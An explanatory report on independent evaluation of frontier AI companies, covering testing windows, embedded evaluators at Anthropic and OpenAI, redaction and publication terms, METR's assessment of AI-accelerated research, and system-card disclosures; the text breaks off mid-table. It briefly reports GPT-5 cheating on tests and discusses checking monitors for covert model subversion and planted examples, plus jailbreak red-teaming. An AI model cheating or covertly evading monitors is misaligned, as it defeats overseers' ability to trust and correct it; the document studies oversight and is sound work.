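A worrying result in one tier leads to testing in the next. The institute called this its ideal and said the tiers were still a work in progress. They still show the problem with a one-week test, in which testers can probably run the automated tests but don't have time to investigate an alarming result thoroughly.

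Charnock and colleagues conclude that with three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. The model can then look safer than it is, because testers never drew out its best performance, or more dangerous, because they had no time to check a surprising result. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside evaluators more than the 20 business days the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

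More recent projects have been longer. METR set a four-week assessment window for its study of four companies, from February 16 to March 16, 2026. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce describes its six-week project, which is due to start in early December 2026. Apollo Research has planned for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI. These projects are separate from pre-launch testing, so they are not evidence that testers now get more time in the weeks before a release.

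Adding weeks of testing at the end can delay a release, and the company may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply. Testers who start during training can avoid both problems, which is one advantage of embedded evaluation.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have started

Six days after Amodei's essay in September 2026, Anthropic explained in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that access "comparable to an employee's" should let evaluators watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the partnership, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Anthropic admitted that many details were undecided and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see.

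The METR team came next, and six of its researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language article on Anthropic's October announcement. Their tools are roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and the company encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic was also in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

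Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work better than the balance of power, because bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. It gave each of the four assessors a separate task. The details below come from OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, as Mowshowitz quotes it, and from Transluce.

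| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, snapshots, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards | Snapshots, records of training and test sessions, and monitoring records from that run |
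| Transluce | Assess how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

METR also had a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's work is the least like an outside check, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work but welcomed the extra help.

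This is more than outside testers normally get, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce has said it will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

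Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Like Anthropic, it also said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation.

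How much these limits matter depends on the question. Transluce can judge the quality of a set of alignment tests without reading anyone's messages. Apollo has a harder task because one of the claims it will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If an engineer saw something odd that the monitors missed and mentioned it only to a colleague, Apollo might never learn of it without open conversations or access to the messages.

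Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy than the pledge. As Anthropic describes it, companies agreed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, which doesn't require giving them employee-like access.

### Why access is not evidence

Even full access would not guarantee a useful assessment. Less than two weeks after the September pledges, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to get useful results from the promised access. Access only gives evaluators a chance to collect evidence, and they still need a clear question, a test that could produce an unwelcome result, and enough people and time to run it.

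A company might claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. An evaluator with access to every log might read only the sessions that the company's monitors flagged, find nothing serious and report no problems. That would show very little about the sessions the monitors did not flag. A second evaluator with the same access could get good evidence about the claim by adding a random sample of the unflagged sessions. They could also plant some examples of subversion and count how many the monitors caught.

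Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around this kind of claim, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tests will be difficult to repeat, because other researchers can't rerun them on a model that never leaves the company.

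Experts can remain uncertain even with good access. In its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain. This uncertainty is not a reason to restrict access, since METR could not have weighed that evidence without seeing it.

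### Secrets on both sides

Companies have serious security reasons for limiting access. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without safeguards. Testers can sometimes work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities alone. According to Charnock and colleagues, a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked list of successful jailbreaks would help other attackers. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how between them. Anthropic adds that details of its computing resources and training are commercially sensitive.

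Some reasons for secrecy are less respectable. Bucknall and colleagues note that a company might hide its training data to avoid copyright claims, or be vague about model versions so that it can submit one for testing and sell another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID number, which would reveal nothing about the model's design but would let testers check that they had examined the released version.

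Evaluators also keep some test material secret from companies. If a company sees the test questions, the questions may end up in the training data, and the next model could score well without being more capable. Companies could also tailor a model to a known scoring method. Leaking questions about cyberattacks may be dangerous. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set because the model ran through an interface that OpenAI controlled.

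Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem. A privacy problem arises when one party requires information that the other wants to keep private, and it is mutual when this happens in both directions. For example, an evaluator may need a model's activations to look for deception, while the company wants the evaluator's prompts so that it can reproduce the result.

Several proposals would protect the company. It can keep the model's weights on its own servers and let testers use special tools through an interface. It can also borrow practices from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of every file opened, and rooms where testers may read documents but not remove them. Apollo Research suggests that an independent evaluator could examine sensitive material and publish only a conclusion. This would keep the details secret, but the public would have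 to trust the evaluator's judgement, and the evidence may be as ambiguous as METR found it to be at Anthropic.

Most of these measures do not protect the evaluator, and some make the evaluator's position worse. A company that runs the server may be able to see every test question. Embedded evaluators are particularly exposed, because Anthropic supplies METR's laptops and OpenAI will provide the devices and infrastructure that Transluce uses on site. Bucknall and colleagues found that existing methods for outside evaluation rarely consider the evaluator's privacy. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), who also argue for going beyond black-box tests, look for safeguards that protect both evaluators and the company's data.

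Technology may eventually help with both problems. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, could run an evaluator's test on a company's model without showing either side the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves, for instance, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

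## Who decides what testers may publish

Testers who see unreleased models and internal documents usually give the company some say over what they publish. The company's influence varies widely, even between reports that one tester wrote about the same company within a few weeks of each other. METR is the easiest tester to follow because it has worked under several arrangements and describes the terms in its reports.

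### Four arrangements

The table runs from the most company control to the least.

| Arrangement | Can the company stop the report? | Can it remove passages? | What readers learn about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | Yes | Yes | Only what the company agrees to |
| Redaction with no public note | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Redaction with a redaction statement | No | Yes | Whether the company removed anything, and whether the conclusions depend on it |
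| Notice only | No | No | The company removes nothing, though it can comment on a draft |

An approval right lets a company block publication of the tester's opinions as well as its own secrets. A redaction right only lets it remove what it told the tester in confidence, so the tester can still publish the conclusion that a model is dangerous. But readers can't tell a weak argument from a strong one whose evidence the company removed unless the report includes a redaction statement.

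Agreements often mix these terms. A company may get only advance notice of a report as a whole but still decide whether testers can publish each confidential fact in it.

### Reports the company could block

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 needed OpenAI's approval. Under those terms, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR, and METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading. METR also reported there that it had caught GPT-5 cheating in many cases, so these terms did not keep every unflattering result from the public.

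A developer and a tester can also edit and approve a text together. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR made a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research. METR (2026) explained in a "note on independence" that it drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR could therefore refuse to endorse a misleading summary. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a small number of its own tests.

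Anthropic had an outright veto over a METR review published on October 20, 2026. The review covered the part of the company's August risk report that deals with misaligned models in high-stakes settings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed the veto and said that Anthropic had removed nothing, and that they had made minor changes after its comments without changing any conclusion. They called the review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they expected different terms in future.

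Anthropic deserves credit for not using the veto, but if it had, the public would probably not have heard about it. A note that a company did not use its veto can appear only on a report that the company did not block, so several such notes do not show that companies never block anything.

Anthropic has accepted harsh reviews too. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found that the evidence in the report did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. Anthropic was expected to revise the report, so METR wrote an updated review. It also published the original review and recommended that version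 to readers, which left a public record of the mistakes even if Anthropic later fixed them.

Rules about redactions don't cover facts that a company leaves out when it writes its own report, as the same review showed. The risk report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

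### A report the companies could not block

METR negotiated more freedom for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, the study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It first wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date and described this as notice, not a request for approval. In response, it made minor edits to correct details or add information.

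The companies still had a lot of control. Until it approved the use of its information, any company could have left the project for any reason without public notice, so readers can't tell whether the four companies in the report were the only ones that started. The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgment was subjective, and that it didn't note the removal of "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims. The report thus combined advance notice for the whole text with some unannounced redactions.

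METR acknowledged that it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that this made it slower to object to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. This might be ordinary caution, but METR listed it among the effects of these relationships. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety. This omission matters more, because a regulator or customer would want to know if one company was much less careful than the others.

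METR describes no contract term that required it to avoid comparisons. But a company that can refuse to take part next time has influence over a report even without the right to approve it. METR stood by its conclusions and called the project an excellent step forward, but wanted later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over publication, citing two people familiar with the talks who declined to be named.

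The companies' position was changing while they negotiated. Until at least October 5, both wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to Reuters' two sources (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). One of the sources said that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all its work with evaluators. Evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. A new evaluator is more likely to misread a result, so Anthropic has good reason to check its drafts. But it could do that by commenting on them, without a right to reject them. The policy also puts the strictest terms on the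 firms with the least experience of negotiating with Anthropic.

OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. This approach is looser than the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which required its written approval. But it does not specify what counts as a large cut, and removing one short sentence can matter more than removing several pages.

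Reuters had also seen a contract with much freer terms. According to Stan, the contract says that companies already using it let evaluation firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. If so, it goes further than any terms METR has described for its own reports, and would show that at least some developers can accept the risk of a secret being published. Much would depend on which details the contract covered and whether the evaluator had to show that publication was necessary.

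METR set out its approach to risk assessment on October 14. Three weeks later, it cited that approach as the basis for its right to attach a redaction statement to the November assessment. This arrangement is stricter than the practice in the Frontier Risk Report, because METR can now disclose redactions without first judging how relevant they are.

Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access the next day and confirmed that METR would publish its results. Evaluators would see safety information that Anthropic felt it could not publish, and would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. METR's next assessment, published in November, included its conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them.

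### The November 2026 assessment

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published its assessment on November 5. The question matters because faster progress leaves everyone else less time to prepare for each new model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

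METR got better access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them.

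The main public evidence for this estimate is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about METR's choice of method. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

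METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but much less sure how much was due to AI rather than other factors. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, and people who work faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

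This evidence is a reasonable case for some acceleration and a weaker one for a doubling. METR had more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR's table of what it had seen but could not describe lists key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

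Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most alarming result in the assessment, since it concerns what happens next. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so a sceptic who suspects that METR overlooked one cannot check.

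Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published benchmarks. That may be right, but METR also said that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. It could be a mistake to ignore the redactions, or to assume that every one of them hides something dramatic.

Anthropic also influenced the assessment before METR wrote it up. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this, so there was nothing to redact. METR disclosed the change and a possible conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR added that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect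 its future access to companies.

The October and November reports show that a company's formal rights are a poor guide to how much it removes. In October Anthropic had the right to block the whole review but removed nothing. In November it removed most of the key evidence. By then METR had seen far more secret material, so there was more to remove. A tester with deeper access may be able to support a better conclusion while showing readers a smaller share of the reasons for it.

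### What readers of the August risk report missed

In its accompanying review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR compared the company's public statements with what it had written privately. In the public version, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The press repeated this almost unchanged. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), for example, reported that the research was significantly faster but that Anthropic did not yet believe its speed had doubled.

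The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

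The public sentence was defensible, because the central estimate was below two and Anthropic leaned towards a lower figure. But readers could not tell from "not yet" whether the figure was 1.3 or 1.97, or that Anthropic thought it might already be above two. This mattered because METR, which had read the private version, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

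This admission of doubt seems unlikely to have helped a rival build anything. Anthropic evidently did not consider it too sensitive for METR to describe in November, almost three months after the risk report came out. The episode is the best argument for outside review even when the company can redact it, because although METR could not publish most of its evidence, it could tell the public that Anthropic's own estimate was closer to the line than the public wording suggested.

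### What secrecy protects

Some findings should stay secret. For example, a tester who finds a prompt that gets past a safeguard against biological weapons should not publish it while it still works. A redaction statement works well here, because readers need to know that the flaw existed, how serious it was and whether the company fixed it, but they don't need the prompt itself.

Trade secrets are a harder case. Anthropic said its November redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That argument also concerns safety, because if AI research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing the methods behind the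 speed could make the danger worse. Mowshowitz, who is very worried about that danger, wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them to get the report at all.

But the details that would help a competitor can also be the ones an outsider needs to judge the risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, an estimate of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms are improving is valuable to a rival, but it is also direct evidence of how quickly the models are becoming more capable. Readers can learn from a redaction statement that such a figure is missing, but they still lack the evidence it would provide. METR found it hard to describe some of the redactions without revealing what it had agreed to hide.

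The statement also can't show that the company removed only what it had to. Under the November terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, even if it wouldn't help a competitor. METR recorded the company's reason for the redactions but, in Brinsa's reading, did not endorse it.

The companies' third worry is that embedded evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. Redacting a report can't prevent this, since the evaluators have already seen the material. The negotiators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. An observer might protect secrets, but company staff may be less candid with an evaluator when a colleague is listening. The ban would have smaller drawbacks, though it could leave companies short of evaluators, because the same few organisations work for several developers.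 Evaluators can also limit what their own staff know. METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames.

A redaction statement would be worth more if the field had settled methods. Readers can trust a financial auditor's short opinion partly because auditors agree on how to check accounts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that nothing similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra notes that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. If the public has to rely on "opaque judgment", outside researchers can't find the errors in it or develop better standards. The essay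 appeared in September, and the November assessment still left readers relying largely on such judgment.

### Letting someone else see the evidence

Showing the secret material to another qualified reader can reduce the need for trust. In 2025, METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's own report on sabotage risks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. But readers of METR's own November assessment have only METR's description of what is missing.

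On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the full report or the missing information, because they were commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

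Byrne replied the same day with a narrower request, recognising the case against publishing commercially sensitive material but asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). The request is a good test of Anthropic's reason for secrecy, because a rival can't learn from a document that stays with the committee. The company would have to argue that the committee might leak it or that sharing it would set an unwelcome precedent. Byrne also thought the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would not depend on the company's goodwill.

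A government that receives test results may not publish them. In October 2024, a few dozen researchers attacked several AI systems at a two-day red-teaming exercise in Virginia run with NIST. Wired reported in August 2025 that they had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and shortcomings in NIST's guidance for testing AI. The report on the exercise was ready before President Biden left office, but NIST had not published it. Wired's anonymous sources said the agency had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

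## What AI companies report about outside tests

Most readers learn about an outside test from the company's system card, where all the negotiation over access and publication may come down to a paragraph or a single sentence. To judge that sentence, a reader needs to know eight things:

1. Who tested the model, and whether the company paid them.
2. Which version they tested, and how it differs from the released one.
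3. What access they had beyond an ordinary customer's.
4. How long they had, and when they finished.
5. What method they used.
6. What they found, including how sure they were.
7. What the company changed as a result.
8. Who wrote the text, and who could edit or block it.

If a company omits one detail about an outside test, the other details it reports can be useless. For example, a finding that experts found no serious weaknesses is good news if they had a month to test a version without safeguards, but it means very little if they had three days with the public product.

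Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, covers most of the list for one tester. METR (2026) wrote the summary of its own work on the same terms as for Mythos 5.1, with a final sign-off after Anthropic's edits. Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation. METR used an early snapshot through an API and got some information from Anthropic, including questionnaire answers and an interview with a researcher. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Besides what Anthropic told it, METR relied mainly on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task about training a small language model quickly. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

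The summary also notes that METR made these observations by September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. METR published its much larger assessment of research at Anthropic four days before the release, and the summary refers readers there for METR's broader view. Without the date, readers would have mistaken an early opinion for METR's latest one. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change, because a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

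### Five companies compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fullest comparison of what companies disclose about outside tests. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered public documents and companies' survey answers up to June 3, 2026, so the Index includes some facts that are missing from the cards.

The table below uses the Index for four companies and the November card for Anthropic. The Anthropic details concern METR's part of the testing. The other four companies have released newer models since June, so their columns show how they reported tests in the months before then. The table omits the seventh item on the list because the Index did not track what companies changed after a test.

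| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark | Grok 4.1 |
| Date of the document | November 9, 2026 | By June 3, 2026 | By June 3, 2026 | By June 3, 2026 | November 17, 2025 |
| Testers | METR; UK AI Security Institute | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AI Security Institute, other red teamers | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty, SecureBio, Frontier Design | None named |
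| Version | Early snapshot | Early snapshots and final launch candidates | Version without the live safeguards for the tester's subject | Helpful-only or base model | Not given |
| Access | API, questionnaire answers, one interview | Up to a helpful-only model; raw reasoning for testers who needed it | API with safety filters off | Higher usage limits than the public, but still capped | Not given |
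| Time | Observations dated September 23 | Longest access between two and three weeks | Longest access between two and three weeks | Not given | Not given |
| Subjects or method | A task in AI research, plus Anthropic's information | Biology, hacking, deception and sabotage | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation | Jailbreaks, hacking, deception, biological threats | Not given |
| Reported result | Substantial step up on checkable tasks | Apollo found no sign of substantially higher risk from scheming than in earlier models | High-level summaries | Summary of Apollo's findings | Not given |
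| Control of the text | METR drafted, Anthropic could edit, METR signed off | OpenAI had the final say | Google DeepMind had the final say | Not given | Not given |

xAI's column is nearly empty partly because the company did not answer the survey, for the first time since the Index began. Outsiders may have tested Grok 4.1 anyway, but a customer has no way to find out.

A long list of testers can also be misleading. METR appeared among OpenAI's outside testers, with a note that its work was "not directly for GPT 5.5". Meta named eight organisations, the most of any company, but half of them worked on biological threats in a role that included planning experiments and interpreting results. This work is useful, but it is closer to consulting than to an independent check.

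OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave their longest-serving tester more than two weeks and at most three. That is less than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues set as a minimum. The companies' other testers may have had much less time, since the survey asked only about the longest period.

OpenAI also told the institute that outsiders finished testing only after staff had been using the model widely, too late to catch any danger in that first period of internal use. The Index calls OpenAI the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use. But its own evidence sheet records that Meta's outside tests finished before wide internal use, which is the safer order. It would be a pity if OpenAI's candour earned it a worse reputation than companies that left the question blank.

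### Unnamed and missing testers

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, describes outside testing in typically vague terms. Anthropic wrote that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers, and that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. The next sentence reads: "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination."

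An executive summary has to be short, but this sentence leaves out nearly everything on the list. "Consistent with" is also a weak claim, because a test too easy to reveal anything would be consistent with Anthropic's conclusion too. That conclusion had two parts, and an outsider who only tried the model could have checked just the first. The second was about the pace of development at Anthropic, which can't be measured without internal records. A reader could easily think that someone independent had confirmed both.

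METR's November estimate of a rough doubling does not flatly contradict Anthropic's statement, because METR attributed only part of the speed-up to AI. But it suggests that the second part of the conclusion was a much closer call than a reader of the card would have guessed. In November, only days after METR's assessment, Anthropic decided that its next model still did not cross the threshold for risks from automated AI research, and Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

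Product announcements can be vaguer still. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that unnamed "testers", who could be staff, customers or outside experts, found that the new models communicate more clearly than their predecessors. Not knowing who judged the models' writing is unlikely to harm anyone, but the same vagueness about who tested a biological safeguard would be a problem.

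An absent tester is even harder to notice. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model is dated September 1, eight days before Kelly's article. A reader relying on the cards alone would have had to compare the testers with those for earlier models to spot the gap. The institute was the only outside tester the Index listed for Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year. The card for Mythos 5.2 again gives the institute its own section. A simple fix would be for each card to list the organisations that tested the previous model and explain any absences.

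### Studies that score the companies

The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Three of the six indicators for risk assessment involve outsiders: independent review of the company's safety evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

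The grades are at best a rough guide to outside testing. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so a company could earn its C+ mostly through in-house work. On the institute's scale, a D means assessments with "no external review", yet Meta got a D+ after naming eight outside organisations. The institute also had to assume that what companies told it was true.

The evidence sheets behind the grades list independent review as "Not Mentioned" for all nine flagship models. Independent review here means that outside experts check a company's own dangerous-capability tests and how the company interpreted them. One expert wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to this kind of check, but they cover the company's risks in general rather than the tests in a particular system card.

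What a company promised matters as much as what its testers found. Many companies have published a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve of these against 65 weighted criteria, with quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

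These scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, took the criteria from a risk management scheme that one of them, Siméon Campos, had proposed earlier, so companies that disagree with the scheme will score badly. It may be fairer to compare companies with what their competitors already promise. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

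Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many companies used words such as "severe" without defining a way to measure them. Suppose a company promises in its framework to pause if a model gives "severe" help to someone making a weapon, and an outside tester reports that novices finished a dangerous task 40% faster with the model. The company can decide afterwards that 40% wasn't severe, and nobody can show that it broke its promise, however detailed the report is. The study graded only written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score.

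An older project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores AI companies on how transparent they are in general. Researchers at Stanford published it in October 2023 and again in May 2024.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that better publications would be enough. They write that outsiders can rarely tell from public information the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions apply more widely, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Companies could easily publish the test conditions, and more testing could help show how widely the conclusions apply. But no one can prove from a card that nothing was left out, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors who can see the confidential material.

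### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what AI companies should include when they report tests of their models. They first consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) about chemical and biological weapons, whether a company's own staff or outsiders run the tests.

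STREAM consists of a checklist, examples of good reporting for each criterion, and a three-page template for companies to fill in. Outsiders can use the same criteria to grade a finished report. One example is the description of TroubleshootingBench in the Future of Life Institute's entry on GPT-5.5. The test has 52 laboratory protocols written down by experts, with three questions about each. According to the entry, the comparison group was 12 people with PhDs, and the expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. The grades in the table are for that short description, not for OpenAI's much longer card.

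| Part of STREAM | What a report should include | Grade for the description |
|---|---|---|
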